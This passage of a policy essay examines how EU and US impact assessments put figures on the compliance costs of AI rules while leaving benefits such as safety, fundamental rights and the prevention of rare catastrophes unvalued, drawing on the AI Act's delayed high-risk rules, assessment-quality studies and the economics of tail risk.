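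### How the Commission weighed the delayed protection

The staff document's section on whether the changes would preserve the Act's objectives also contains no figures. On fundamental rights, the European Commission accepted that the delay could postpone the Act's benefits. It weighed this against the risk that applying the rules on time would be practically impossible or extremely costly, which would restrict firms' freedom to conduct a business. It concluded that the delay "appears proportionate".

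To call the delay proportionate, the Commission needed some idea of how much protection would be lost, and it offered none. There is still a good argument for the delay, because a hiring company with no standard to follow and no authority to answer to may do little to protect applicants even if the rules formally apply. Delaying rules that would have worked badly loses less protection than delaying rules that would have worked well.

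The difficulty of predicting catastrophes explains little of this gap, because some harms, such as unfair treatment of job applicants, are common enough to study. Officials could have estimated how many applicants high-risk systems would assess in 16 months and applied a range of error rates. The result would have been rough, but perhaps no rougher than the €1,000 figure for literacy.

The European Commission expected no change in safety, because the amendments would not alter the Act's requirements or the systems it covers. This reasoning overlooks the delay, since a safety requirement that starts a year later prevents no harm during that year, although existing product-safety law still applies. In the memorandum introducing the proposal, the Commission also said it expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights. The memorandum mentions "non-quantifiable benefits", but these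 are the benefits of simpler rules.

Some of the lost protection may also outlast the delay. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law that legislators eventually adopted, a provider that has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can generally keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. A later start date gives providers more time to bring such systems to market. The Commission recorded a temporary saving as a yearly one, and it described the loss of protection as a postponement, although the loss could continue for years in some products.

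### What legislators adopted

The European Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and the law is dated 8 July. It differs from the proposal in several ways.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules | Start once standards or other support are available, by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest | Start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
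| AI literacy | End the duty on firms | Firms must support staff literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level |
| Exempt systems | End registration | Keep registration, with shorter entries |
| Marking of AI-generated content | Six more months for systems already on sale | Four more months |
| Sexual images | No new ban | Ban AI that produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |

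Legislators also took AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. They gave the Commission until August 2028 to add requirements to the EU's machinery law that provide a consistent level of protection.

The fixed dates make the postponement certain, whereas under the proposal the high-risk rules could have started earlier if the standards had arrived early. Firms can plan products with more certainty, but the public may wait longer for protection. Legislators also kept part of the literacy duty, whose proposed removal accounted for the largest saving in the Commission's table. The €222.75 million estimate is therefore for a change that legislators did not adopt. Firms should still save something because the new duty is lighter, but if it costs them €500 a year on average, half the estimated saving disappears.

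These differences undermine the Commission's reason for not carrying out an impact assessment. Other options evidently existed, because legislators chose some of them. An assessment could have compared fixed dates with flexible ones, or a softer literacy duty with none.

They also suggest that the savings did not decide everything. Niestadt reports that the EU's data protection authorities had opposed the original changes to literacy and registration, and that consumer groups and the doctors' association shared their concerns. In the law's preamble, legislators called the registration of exempt systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They may have kept it because they thought this benefit, though described only in words, outweighed a small saving. Ordinary bargaining between the Parliament and the member states could also explain the decision, and the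 text alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The new ban is further evidence that legislators do not respond only to numbers. They imposed it through a European Union law meant to simplify regulation, and it also requires some providers to have adequate safeguards against misuse. In the preamble, they justified the ban by describing the abuse of women and children, without putting a value on the harm. However, people had already seen this harm, and few would dispute that it was serious. Legislators may find it harder to act on a description of something that has never happened.

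None of the savings in the Commission's table came from the duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, the part of the AI Act aimed at the largest harms. The table covers high-risk systems, literacy, registration and the cost of supervision. The 2021 assessment did not cover the systemic-risk duties either, because legislators added them later. The two studies therefore provide no evidence that burden accounting has weakened the EU's rules on catastrophic risk, but they also don't estimate what those rules are worth. They do show how officials treated the harms of more ordinary AI, which should have been easier to count.

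### Two American cases

A US example is closer to catastrophic risk. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed requiring companies that develop the most powerful AI models to report regularly to the government on their plans, security and safety test results. The department estimated the burden in hours, as the Paperwork Reduction Act requires, but it did not have to put a value on an early warning about a dangerous model.

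The omission probably made little difference, because so few companies train such models that the total burden was bound to be small. In January 2025, before the department had adopted a final rule, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal. The revocation was a change of policy by a new administration, and the estimate of burden hours isn't needed to explain it.

The California Privacy Protection Agency went further and put a dollar value on benefits as well as costs when it assessed its rules on cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments and automated decision-making. State law requires a full economic assessment of major regulations. The agency valued the benefits mainly by estimating how much businesses and consumers would save from less cybercrime.

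Cybercrime is relatively easy to value because victims report their losses and the FBI publishes annual totals. An analyst can assume that better security will prevent some share of those losses. The assumed share may be badly wrong, but critics can see it and argue for another. Unfair decisions by automated systems are harder to value this way because the people affected often never learn of them.

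## What studies of many assessments show

European officials estimated the AI Act's costs in euros but described the protection it would provide mostly in words. Studies of other impact assessments show that this imbalance is common, though often less extreme. Most researchers who study it use a scorecard, a fixed list of questions such as whether an assessment values any benefit in money. A good score shows that officials produced an estimate, but the estimate may still be wrong, or ministers may have ignored it.

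### How often officials quantify costs and benefits

*How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?* (Hahn and Dudley, 2007) used 79 yes-or-no questions to score 74 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) analyses from 1982 to 1999. The EPA put at least some costs in dollars in all 74, but did the same for benefits in only about half. More than 80% of the analyses quantified some benefit in units such as tonnes of pollution or lives saved, so the agency often had quantities from which to estimate a dollar value. Two analyses estimated how many lives a rule would save but put no benefit in dollars, although economists had studied the value of a statistical life for years.

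The agency also failed to calculate a net benefit in 16 of the 39 analyses that gave some costs and some benefits in dollars. Under each president, it estimated what the federal government would spend on administering the rule in at most 30% of the analyses. Hahn and Dudley found no clear trend in quality from Reagan's presidency to Clinton's, which suggests that quality doesn't depend much on whether a government favours regulation.

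*A Statistical Analysis of the Quality of Impact Assessment* (Renda, Cecot and Hahn, 2007) found that the European Commission's early assessments typically left out important economic information, and that their quality may have fallen between 2003 and mid-2005. *An evaluation of the quality of impact assessment in the European Union* (Cecot, Hahn and colleagues, 2008) found more economic information in recent assessments, and better assessments for expensive proposals. Those for the costliest EU proposals were about as good as American ones. *Comparing the Content of Regulatory Impact Assessments* (Fritsch, Radaelli and Schrefler, 2013) coded 477 British and 296 Commission assessments from 2005 to 2010 and also found steady improvement.

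The most useful recent figures come from the European Parliament's research service, where Anglmayer, Capdevila Penalva and colleagues (2025), in *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments*, reviewed 143 of the 203 assessments that the Commission published between December 2019 and November 2024. Instead of answering yes or no, they judged whether officials had quantified an assessment's costs and benefits fully, partly or not at all. Officials had fully quantified the costs in 42% of the assessments and the benefits in 26%. They had partly quantified costs in another 52% and benefits in another 60%. The study's counts for each full year give these shares:

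| Year | Costs fully quantified | Benefits fully quantified |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 18% |
| 2021 | 31% | 16% |
| 2022 | 39% | 32% |
| 2023 | 64% | 36% |

Officials got better at quantifying both costs and benefits, but in 2023 they became much better at quantifying costs. The Commission's "one in, one out" policy may explain part of the gap, because it requires officials to report new administrative costs so that they can offset them. By the third quarter of 2022, nearly all the assessments in the sample complied. The policy gives officials no similar reason to quantify the harm a rule prevents. Still, the 2023 sample has only about 36 assessments, so a few unusual proposals could account for much of that year's jump.

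The AI Act's assessment included a forecast of GDP growth, so its benefits would probably count as partly quantified. The 60% of assessments with partly quantified benefits may therefore include others in which officials counted an economic gain but not the protection the rules would provide. Anglmayer and colleagues found that officials assessed economic effects more systematically, and to a higher standard, than social and environmental ones. EPA officials who did not price a benefit had usually at least counted something, but the Commission's officials counted nothing for safety or fundamental rights in the AI Act's assessment.

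Some assessments also lack figures for costs. *Speed Over Substance* (Saravakos, 2026), a paper for a network of free-market think tanks, cites an index of EU directives from 2022 to 2024 in which only 61% of assessments measured financial or administrative costs. Anglmayer and colleagues found at least some quantified costs in 94% of assessments, but their sample was different, and the index may include more directives with little economic content.

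Analysis can also be weak when the stakes are high. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the seven assessments behind the proposals for the EU's 2028–2034 budget, worth almost €1.8 trillion, were of limited quality. Yet the European Commission can cite the OECD's *Regulatory Policy Outlook 2025* as recognition that its system is one of the most advanced of its kind, and it scores highest in the OECD's rankings for consultation. A government can consult widely and still publish an assessment that doesn't estimate the benefits.

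### Whether predicted costs come true

Like a benefit described in words, a cost in euros is a forecast, although it looks more solid. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared regulators' predictions for 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules with later estimates of what the rules had cost. The regulators had overestimated the total cost of 12 rules and underestimated that of six.

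A rule can cost less than expected because it achieves less. Suppose officials expect a rule to remove 100,000 tonnes of a pollutant at €100 a tonne, or €10 million in total. If it removes only 60,000 tonnes at the same cost per tonne, it costs €6 million, but its benefits also fall by about 40%. Harrington and colleagues found that overestimates of total cost often arose this way. For rules from the EPA and the US workplace-safety regulator, the predicted cost per unit was too high about as often as it was too low. It was consistently too high for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, which let firms look for the cheapest method.

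New technology also made some rules cheaper than regulators had expected. In other cases, regulators had deliberately estimated the maximum cost, as the Commission did for the AI Act. Pressure from industry can also lead to overestimates, because firms complain when a published figure is too low but have little reason to object when it is too high.

Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, are more cautious about the general pattern. Earlier reviews had found more overestimates than underestimates, but their samples were small and often overlapped, and some measured only part of the cost. Fraas and colleagues reviewed 28 later studies of 13 EPA rules, but only a few of those studies gave evidence about a rule's total cost. For nearly 70% of the rules, though, firms complied in ways substantially different from what the EPA had predicted.

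That finding matters for AI because the Commission had to guess, before standards existed, how firms would comply. Firms might automate much of the documentation and spend less than the Commission expected, or find that a vague duty requires far more work. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so nobody can compare the forecast with the result.

Even an accurate forecast of direct costs can leave out a large loss. Harrington and colleagues did not try to measure discouraged investment, slower innovation or lost management time. They cite models of the whole US economy in which the long-run social cost of regulation is 30–50% higher than direct compliance spending. If the same ratio applied to the upper estimate of €600 million a year for the AI Act's compliance and outside checks, the social cost would be €780–900 million a year. The ratio may well be different for AI, since delaying a useful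 new product can cost society much more than the firm spends on paperwork. Supporters of AI safety rules who ask officials to count uncertain benefits should expect them to count these uncertain costs too.

Businesses may also not notice the savings that governments estimate. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed businesses during the 2005–2010 programme to cut administrative burdens by 25%. Few had noticed an improvement, although departments were reporting large savings. The savings may still have been real, because an owner can easily overlook a few hours saved on an annual form. But firms that do not notice a saving are unlikely to hire or invest because of it.

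### The €31 billion estimate for the AI Act

In 2021 a cost estimate for the AI Act spread widely without most of its conditions. It came from the supporting study for the Commission's impact assessment, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The researchers estimated how much five requirements would add to the cost of an average AI system costing €170,000 to develop, if the firm did none of the required work already. Data, documentation and information for users together added €10,780, as in the Commission's assessment. Human oversight added €7,764, and accuracy and robustness added €10,733. The total was €29,277, about 17% of the development cost.

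That July the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, by Benjamin Mueller. Mueller estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The annual cost would reach €10.9 billion by 2025, nearly 17% of the €65 billion of AI investment in the Commission's high forecast for that year. Mueller also described a firm with a turnover of €10 million that would pay up to €400,000 to put one high-risk system on the market and lose 40% of its profit.

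Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who had helped write the CEPS study, replied in September with *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. They objected that the €31 billion estimate applied the extra cost to all AI, while the requirements cover only high-risk systems, which the Commission put at 5–15% of AI systems. They added that 17% was a maximum for firms that met none of the requirements in their normal business.

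The €400,000 figure also depended on the extreme case of a firm with no quality management system, a set of documented procedures for checking its own work. CEPS had estimated that such a firm would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The highest set-up cost plus one year of maintenance comes to roughly €400,000. Many firms already have such a system, and a firm that sells several products does not need a new one for each.

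The CEPS analysis was right about the main error. If the requirements cover 5–15% of AI, the same method gives €1.6–4.7 billion over five years instead of €31 billion. Removing the third of the work that the Commission expected firms to do anyway lowers the range to about €1.0–3.1 billion. Mueller's worry about the small firm is still reasonable, because a start-up with a single high-risk product and no quality management system cannot spread the cost of setting one up.

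Critics could correct the €31 billion estimate because CEPS had published its assumptions, which is an advantage of putting a figure on something. But they debated only whether the Act was likely to cost €1 billion or €31 billion, not how much harm it might prevent.

### Whether the figures change decisions

There is little evidence on whether officials and legislators act on the figures in an assessment. *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2008) reviewed American and European research and found only a tenuous link between economic analysis and policy. A 2010 report by the European Court of Auditors was more positive. It found that the Commission used its impact assessments to design its proposals better, and that people in the Parliament and the Council found the assessments helpful, though an assessment can be helpful without changing the outcome.

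The record of the Regulatory Scrutiny Board suggests that a bad assessment rarely stops a proposal. In the sample that Anglmayer and colleagues reviewed, the Board rejected 61 of the 143 drafts at first reading and five of them twice. The Board has no veto, and the Commission went ahead with all five proposals. Officials revised the main text and won the Board's approval at a third attempt in only one case, on equal pay. The Board's criticism may still have improved other drafts, since assessments that took full account of its comments scored better than those that took partial account.

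Anglmayer and colleagues also found that 71% of the Commission's proposals were fully coherent with their assessments. Officials may have followed the evidence, or they may have written the assessments to fit choices already made. A third of the assessments did not offer entirely realistic alternatives, as one would expect if at least some of the choices came first.

Legislators then change the proposals without new figures. According to the European Commission, the Parliament used to assess some of its own substantial amendments but no longer does, and the Council has never assessed its own. Legislators added the AI Act's duties on AI literacy and systemic risk in this way.

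None of these studies compares similar proposals with and without a monetary estimate of benefits, which is roughly the comparison needed to show that leaving out the estimate led to weaker rules. The studies support the claim that official documents often describe the value of protection incompletely, but they provide much less support for the claim that governments would have chosen differently with complete information about it.

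### Proposals with no assessment

Some proposals have no impact assessment at all. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (November 2025) examined three cases in which the Commission had cited urgency. One proposal reduced companies' duties to check for environmental and human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains. It was part of the first "omnibus" package, a set of proposals that amend several laws at once to simplify them. The other two cases concerned migrant smuggling and environmental conditions for farmers. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found procedural failings that together amounted to maladministration.

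The Commission's rules allowed exceptions for "political urgency" but did not define it. Anjinho concluded that the Commission read the term so broadly that any situation could be urgent if its leaders decided it was. The Commission's documents called simplification a "priority", but she did not accept that this meant the same as "urgent". In the omnibus case, the Commission could produce only an email that gave no reason for the exception, and in the other two cases it had no written record of the decision. It also gave its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the omnibus proposal.

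The farming case is the most closely connected to burden accounting. The Commission proposed the law in March 2024, after farmers' protests, and it was in place by mid-May. The document meant to replace the impact assessment appeared more than nine months after the proposal, too late to inform the vote. Most of the studies officials relied on dealt with the administrative burden on farmers rather than with other effects, such as those on the environment.

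The Commission replied that its better regulation rules are flexible tools and do not legally bind it. It said it had gathered enough evidence, partly from the assessments behind the original laws, and had good reasons to hurry. Companies would soon have had to start complying with duties it planned to change, and some of the farmers' protests had turned violent. Legislators had also passed the farming proposal within two months without substantial changes, which the Commission took as confirmation of the urgency.

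Anjinho accepted that the Commission must sometimes act quickly, and she left it to legislators to judge whether the evidence was good enough. Her finding therefore does not show that the proposals were bad. The Parliament thought it necessary to commission substitute impact assessments for the smuggling proposals, so at least some legislators wanted more evidence than they had.

The Digital Omnibus on AI was not among the three cases, and the Commission did not rely on urgency when it skipped that assessment. In both situations, the Commission had to judge how much the effects mattered before anyone had studied them.

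### More assessments with a narrower focus

The Commission responded to Anjinho in its policy paper of 28 April 2026 on better regulation. When it decides whether a proposal is urgent, it will consider shocks or crises, the consequences of delay, legal deadlines, and a political context that requires urgent action. For urgent proposals with significant effects, it promises an impact assessment "where feasible", which the Regulatory Scrutiny Board will review. In exceptional cases the Commissioner responsible for better regulation can waive these steps, which leaves only the short analysis due within three months. The Commission will record each exception and explain it when it publishes the proposal.

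The paper's other main change concerns proportionality, the principle that the depth of an assessment should match the importance of the proposal. Officials will start with a "matrix of key impacts" and concentrate on the effects they consider significant. Proposals that make an existing law more efficient without significantly altering its objectives will count as "targeted initiatives". The Board will issue recommendations on these, but will still give a positive or negative opinion on major proposals.

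The Commission argues that narrower assessments will allow it to produce more of them. Under the old rules, officials in a hurry often had to choose between a long study and none, and they chose none for several simplification proposals. A short assessment that the Board has checked would be better than none. The European Parliament has also regretted that the Commission carries out fewer assessments, so it may welcome more, although it wants a cost-benefit analysis for every major initiative.

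The organisations that complained to the Ombudsman fear that the additional assessments will leave out more effects, including those on health, the environment and fundamental rights. They want urgency to mean events such as natural disasters and public health emergencies, and say simplification should never qualify. They see a conflict of interest because the Commissioner who decides on exceptions is also responsible for simplification. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, argues that the meetings the Commission increasingly uses in place of standard consultations favour large lobbies.

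Saravakos supports simpler laws but, like environmental groups, criticizes the reform, warning that it puts speed before quality and could weaken both impact assessments and safeguards. Saravakos also points out that member states write less than half of EU directives into national law on time, so passing laws faster in Brussels may only add to the backlog.

Anjinho closed the three cases in June 2026 without deciding whether the reform was good enough. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), she welcomed the promise to record exceptions but called the reference to "political context" too vague. She also noted that the promise seems to cover only requests from the Commission's departments, while in her three cases the instruction had come from the Commission's leadership. She will look at the reform again once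 the Commission has revised its detailed guidelines.

The Digital Omnibus on AI would probably have counted as a targeted initiative. Under the new approach it might have had a short assessment and comments from the Board, which is more than it received. The matrix would have determined whether that assessment considered the protection lost during the delay. Officials could easily leave out a tail risk at that stage, because they choose the significant effects before they analyse them in depth.

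## What theory says about leaving a rare, large loss out of the sum

An official who leaves a benefit blank has, for most purposes, valued it at zero. Suppose a safety rule costs firms €10 million a year, saves them €6 million in product recalls, and prevents some deaths that the official describes only in words. The net figure is −€4 million, the same as if the rule saved nobody. A minister who reads the description may still support the rule, as EU legislators did with the register of exempt AI systems. But when someone adds the figure to a national total, ranks it against other rules or checks it against a target, they use it without the description.

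The American law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner have argued that agencies should use informed guesses to put numbers on such benefits, even when there is little evidence. Unlike a blank, even a bad guess gives critics a number to correct, as they did with the €31 billion estimate for the AI Act.

### Two rules with the same expected benefit

Blanks are especially likely when the harm is rare, because officials usually estimate benefits from past losses. The two rules below are equally valuable.

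| | Rule against frequent accidents | Rule against a rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | €4 million | €4 million |
| Harm prevented | 100 accidents a year, at €100,000 each | A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing €10 billion |
| Expected benefit per year | €10 million | €10 million |
| Expected net benefit per year | €6 million | €6 million |
| Benefit suggested by the 20 years before the rule | About €10 million | Probably zero |

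The chance of 20 years without the disaster is 0.999<sup>20</sup>, or about 98%. An analyst who relies on those years will report a net loss of €4 million a year for the second rule. In the other 2% of cases, the record will almost always contain one disaster, which gives an average disaster loss of €500 million a year, 50 times too high. The record is right on average across many countries, but in any one country it is usually too low. This may be why governments neglect a danger for decades and then regulate it heavily after the first disaster.

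A pure burden count records each rule as €4 million that could be saved. A bias against preventing rare disasters arises when officials also count benefits, estimating them from the historical record, or when they correct their mistakes. If a government abolishes the first rule, accidents return within weeks and someone complains. If it abolishes the second, it will probably see only the saving for the next 20 years.

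A clean record is weak evidence of safety, even when the danger is large. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that these helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. A shuttle with a 1-in-10 chance of exploding on every launch would have a 39% chance of surviving nine of them (0.9<sup>9</sup>).

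*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) found no public regulatory assessment that tried to value preventing a pandemic, a bioterrorist attack or a disaster caused by hostile AI. The US Supreme Court has also let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero in some circumstances. The legal scholar Noam Kolt thinks conventional risk analysis leads policymakers to dismiss whatever seems improbable or is hard to quantify. But officials can estimate a loss before it happens. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks.

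### Why a typical estimate misses most of the loss

Analysts who consider the future often work from a typical case, such as the most likely or median outcome. This works well when extreme outcomes are rare and not much worse than ordinary ones, but it fails when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses are common enough to account for much of the total.

| Outcome in a given year | Probability | Loss | Contribution to expected loss |
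|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Minor incident | 9% | €10 million | €0.9 million |
| Major incident | 0.9% | €1 billion | €9 million |
| Disaster | 0.1% | €100 billion | €100 million |
| Total | 100% | | €109.9 million |

The median loss and the most likely loss are both zero. Even an unusually careful analyst, who prepares for everything except the worst year in a thousand, finds only €9.9 million of the €109.9 million expected loss, because the disaster accounts for the other 91%.

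Tails matter this much only when losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink. If each step down the table multiplied the loss by five instead of 100, the disaster would cost €250 million and contribute €0.25 million to a total of €1.6 million. An analyst who ignored it would underestimate the total by only about 16%.

Enough past data can show which pattern applies. Phillips-Robins compares the American stock market since 1871 with a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights. A bell curve with the same average and spread would predict a largest monthly gain of about 16% in 150 years, but the actual largest was 50.3%. Pandemics, wars and earthquakes also have heavy tails. For a new technology, an analyst has to assume a shape for the tail, and two assumptions that give similar predictions for ordinary years can give enormously different ones for disasters.

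### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman examined the extreme case of this problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His "dismal theorem" is about climate change, but the argument is general.

The argument starts with uncertainty about the spread of outcomes. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, but nobody knows whether its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is one unit or three. An analyst who uses the average, two, puts the chance of an outcome more than six units below the mean at 0.13%. Giving each possibility equal weight raises that chance to 1.1%, about eight times as high, with nearly all of it coming from the wider curve. For an outcome more than 12 units below the mean, equal weighting gives a chance about 16,000 times as high as the analyst's estimate. With few past observations and no firm upper limit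 on the spread, averaging over every possibility produces a fat tail, in which the probability of an outcome falls very slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

Weitzman then adds a standard assumption about risk aversion, that an extra euro is worth more to people who have less. In the usual formula, its value is proportional to

1 ÷ C<sup>η</sup>

where C is consumption, what people have to live on, and η (eta) measures risk aversion. If η is 2, an extra euro is worth 100 times as much when consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to a hundredth.

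An analyst calculates what a guaranteed extra euro in the future is worth now by multiplying its value in each possible future by the probability of that future and adding up the results. Each tenfold fall in consumption makes the euro 100 times as valuable. If the probability always drops by clearly more than a factor of 100 at each step, the terms shrink and the sum is finite. With Weitzman's fat tail, the probability eventually drops by less than that, so the terms keep growing and the sum has no limit. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up almost everything to make the future slightly safer.

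Few economists take the dismal theorem literally. William Nordhaus, who built some of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that it holds only under limited conditions, which many kinds of uncertainty do not meet. The economist Robert Pindyck objected to its assumption about risk aversion, under which the value of an extra euro rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If that value has a maximum, however high, the sum is finite even with a fat tail. Pindyck also showed that, with such a maximum, a thin tail can sometimes justify more spending than a fat one.

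There are good reasons to accept that losses have a maximum. The worst possible loss is human extinction, and people do not treat even their own death as infinitely bad, since they accept small risks of dying for money or convenience.

Anthoff and Tol tested the theorem on estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by an extra tonne of emissions. They measured how slowly the tail of the estimates falls, because there is no finite average if the tail falls slowly enough. Results from two of three widely used climate models did not support the theorem. Results from the third did when future losses counted almost as much as present ones. Previously published estimates, taken together, could not rule out the theorem.

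Weitzman (2011) replied to critics that the basic ideas mattered more than the technicalities. Setting a maximum loss removes the infinity, but the answer may then depend mostly on where the analyst sets that maximum. In the table of incidents and disasters, the largest loss is €100 billion. If one disaster in ten instead cost €10 trillion, the expected loss would rise from about €110 million to €1.1 billion a year, and records of ordinary years could not show which figure was right.

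Nordhaus accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions. Weitzman's theorem does not justify unlimited spending on safety, but this point is enough to make a single central estimate of a catastrophic risk misleading. Officials would do better to publish several estimates that make different assumptions about the probability of extreme losses.

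### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Spending more now is only one response to uncertainty about a rare, large loss. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, Nordhaus concluded that the right response also depends on how well society can use new knowledge to prevent the disaster. If society can learn in time, it may gain by postponing an irreversible step, a gain economists call option value.

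Suppose a new AI system has a 95% chance of being safe and bringing society €200 million in benefits, and a 5% chance of causing €3 billion of permanent damage. Releasing it now has an expected value of

0.95 × 200 − 0.05 × 3,000 = €40 million

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve the release. But if a year of testing would reveal whether the system was safe, and the delay would cost only €20 million in lost benefits, the developer could test it first and release it only if it passed. The expected value would then be

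0.95 × (200 − 20) = €171 million

Waiting is therefore worth €131 million more than releasing the system at once.

This depends on the damage being permanent and on the tests working. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous system after only €100 million of damage, immediate release would be worth €185 million and waiting would be a mistake. If a year of testing revealed nothing, society would bear the same risk a year later and the expected value would fall to €21 million.

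Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that governments have a legal duty to act on AI before the science is certain. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures if delay could have irreversible consequences.

Option value can also justify waiting to regulate, because laws can be hard to reverse. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, warn that regulatory systems are "stickier" than people expect. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer made largely obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. If regulators will understand AI much better in three years, a detailed rule today could commit them to the wrong design.

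But waiting helps only if regulators learn something before the harm occurs. Winter and Bullock add that governments need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, and will probably start too late if they wait until the danger is obvious. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on information and on the ability to act.

Casper and colleagues reach a similar position by separating two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while *process* regulation limits how they go about it, such as by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. If a registration threshold turns out to be too low, some companies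 will have done unnecessary paperwork, which Casper and colleagues consider practically negligible next to the large-scale risks of AI.

That comparison overstates the benefit of registration, which would remove only a small part of those risks. But the point about regret is sound. In the example above, reports that made the tests possible would be worth having even if they cost €20 million. If the system turned out to be safe, society would lose at most that €20 million on the reports, and legislators could repeal the duty, whereas they could not undo €3 billion of permanent damage.

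Casper and colleagues also answer the complaint that such duties are a heavy burden. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. They respond to the fear that reports will lead to stricter laws by arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. A developer might reasonably answer that officials sometimes overreact to alarming reports. Reports also have no option value if nobody reads them.

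Process rules consist largely of information obligations, and the Standard Cost Model was designed to estimate what such obligations cost. Its figures are therefore most detailed for process rules, but they leave out the main benefit of those rules, which is better decisions later.

### What burden counts omit on the other side

Burden counts also leave out costs, some of them very large. Suppose a medicine designed with AI would prevent 5,000 deaths a year, and an approval rule delays it by three months. About 1,250 people die who would otherwise have lived. At €3.5 million per life, the loss is about €4.4 billion, but the burden count includes only the cost of the application. These deaths are as hard to see as a disaster that a rule prevents, because nobody records which patients might have lived if a medicine had arrived sooner.

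An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, uses drug approval to make this point. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies it to self-driving cars, health tools and AI for cybersecurity. Winter and Bullock, who do not oppose all regulation, think barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that nuclear plants would have avoided.

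Law & Liberty's *AI's Future*, an essay against a proposed American agency that would license AI developers, explains why officials may neglect such losses. Officials are blamed for approving a harmful product but hear few complaints when they block a useful one, because the public does not notice a company that never existed. The essay argues that investors would avoid companies that might not get a licence, and that AI sped up Covid vaccines and treatments. It concludes that slowing AI would leave people more exposed to other dangers, such as climate change and asteroids.

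The law professor John McGinnis made a similar argument in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He called it infeasible to regulate or give up potentially harmful kinds of AI, and argued that restraint would strengthen "the worst nations on earth" because AI is so important to military power. He wanted governments to support "friendly" AI instead, so that it would be more likely to arrive before dangerous kinds. He also expected AI to help people judge the risks of other technologies, such as biotechnology. If he is right, a rule that slows careful developers could make a disaster more likely.

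Regulation can also protect large companies from competition, because a fixed compliance cost takes a much larger share of a start-up's revenue. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) and Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) both make this objection to government approval of new models, although the Brookings commentary still supports a dedicated AI regulator. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting smaller firms from the main duties, as California did.

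Lyons also doubts that approval would work. Developers cannot predict every failure of their own models, so an official certificate might give users a false sense of security. Lyons prefers lawsuits and self-policing, and cites Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release its Mythos model to the public for the time being, after tests showed that it could find and exploit security flaws throughout the digital economy. That decision is evidence that a company can act without a legal order, but it is little evidence of what a less cautious competitor would do with a similar model. Mythos also shows that some dangerous abilities have already arrived, which weakens the case for waiting in the 2023 Law & Liberty essay. The essay assumed that any existential threat was still distant and that regulators would know more by the time it was close.

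Most of these objections apply to rules that delay or forbid a product. Filing an incident report does not keep a medicine from patients. It can still take engineers' time, and a very broad reporting duty could discourage small firms, but the uncounted cost of reporting is likely far smaller than that of licensing.

### When tiny probabilities justify anything

When a decision relies on expected loss, a tiny chance of an enormous outcome can dominate it. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and critics of expected loss can exploit this weakness. Phillips-Robins cites a "minimum estimate" by Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, that human extinction would cost $600 trillion. A regulator could justify a $500 million rule by saying that it reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million, which would be worth $600 million. If the true reduction were one in a billion, the benefit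 would be only $600,000, and nobody can tell such small probabilities apart.

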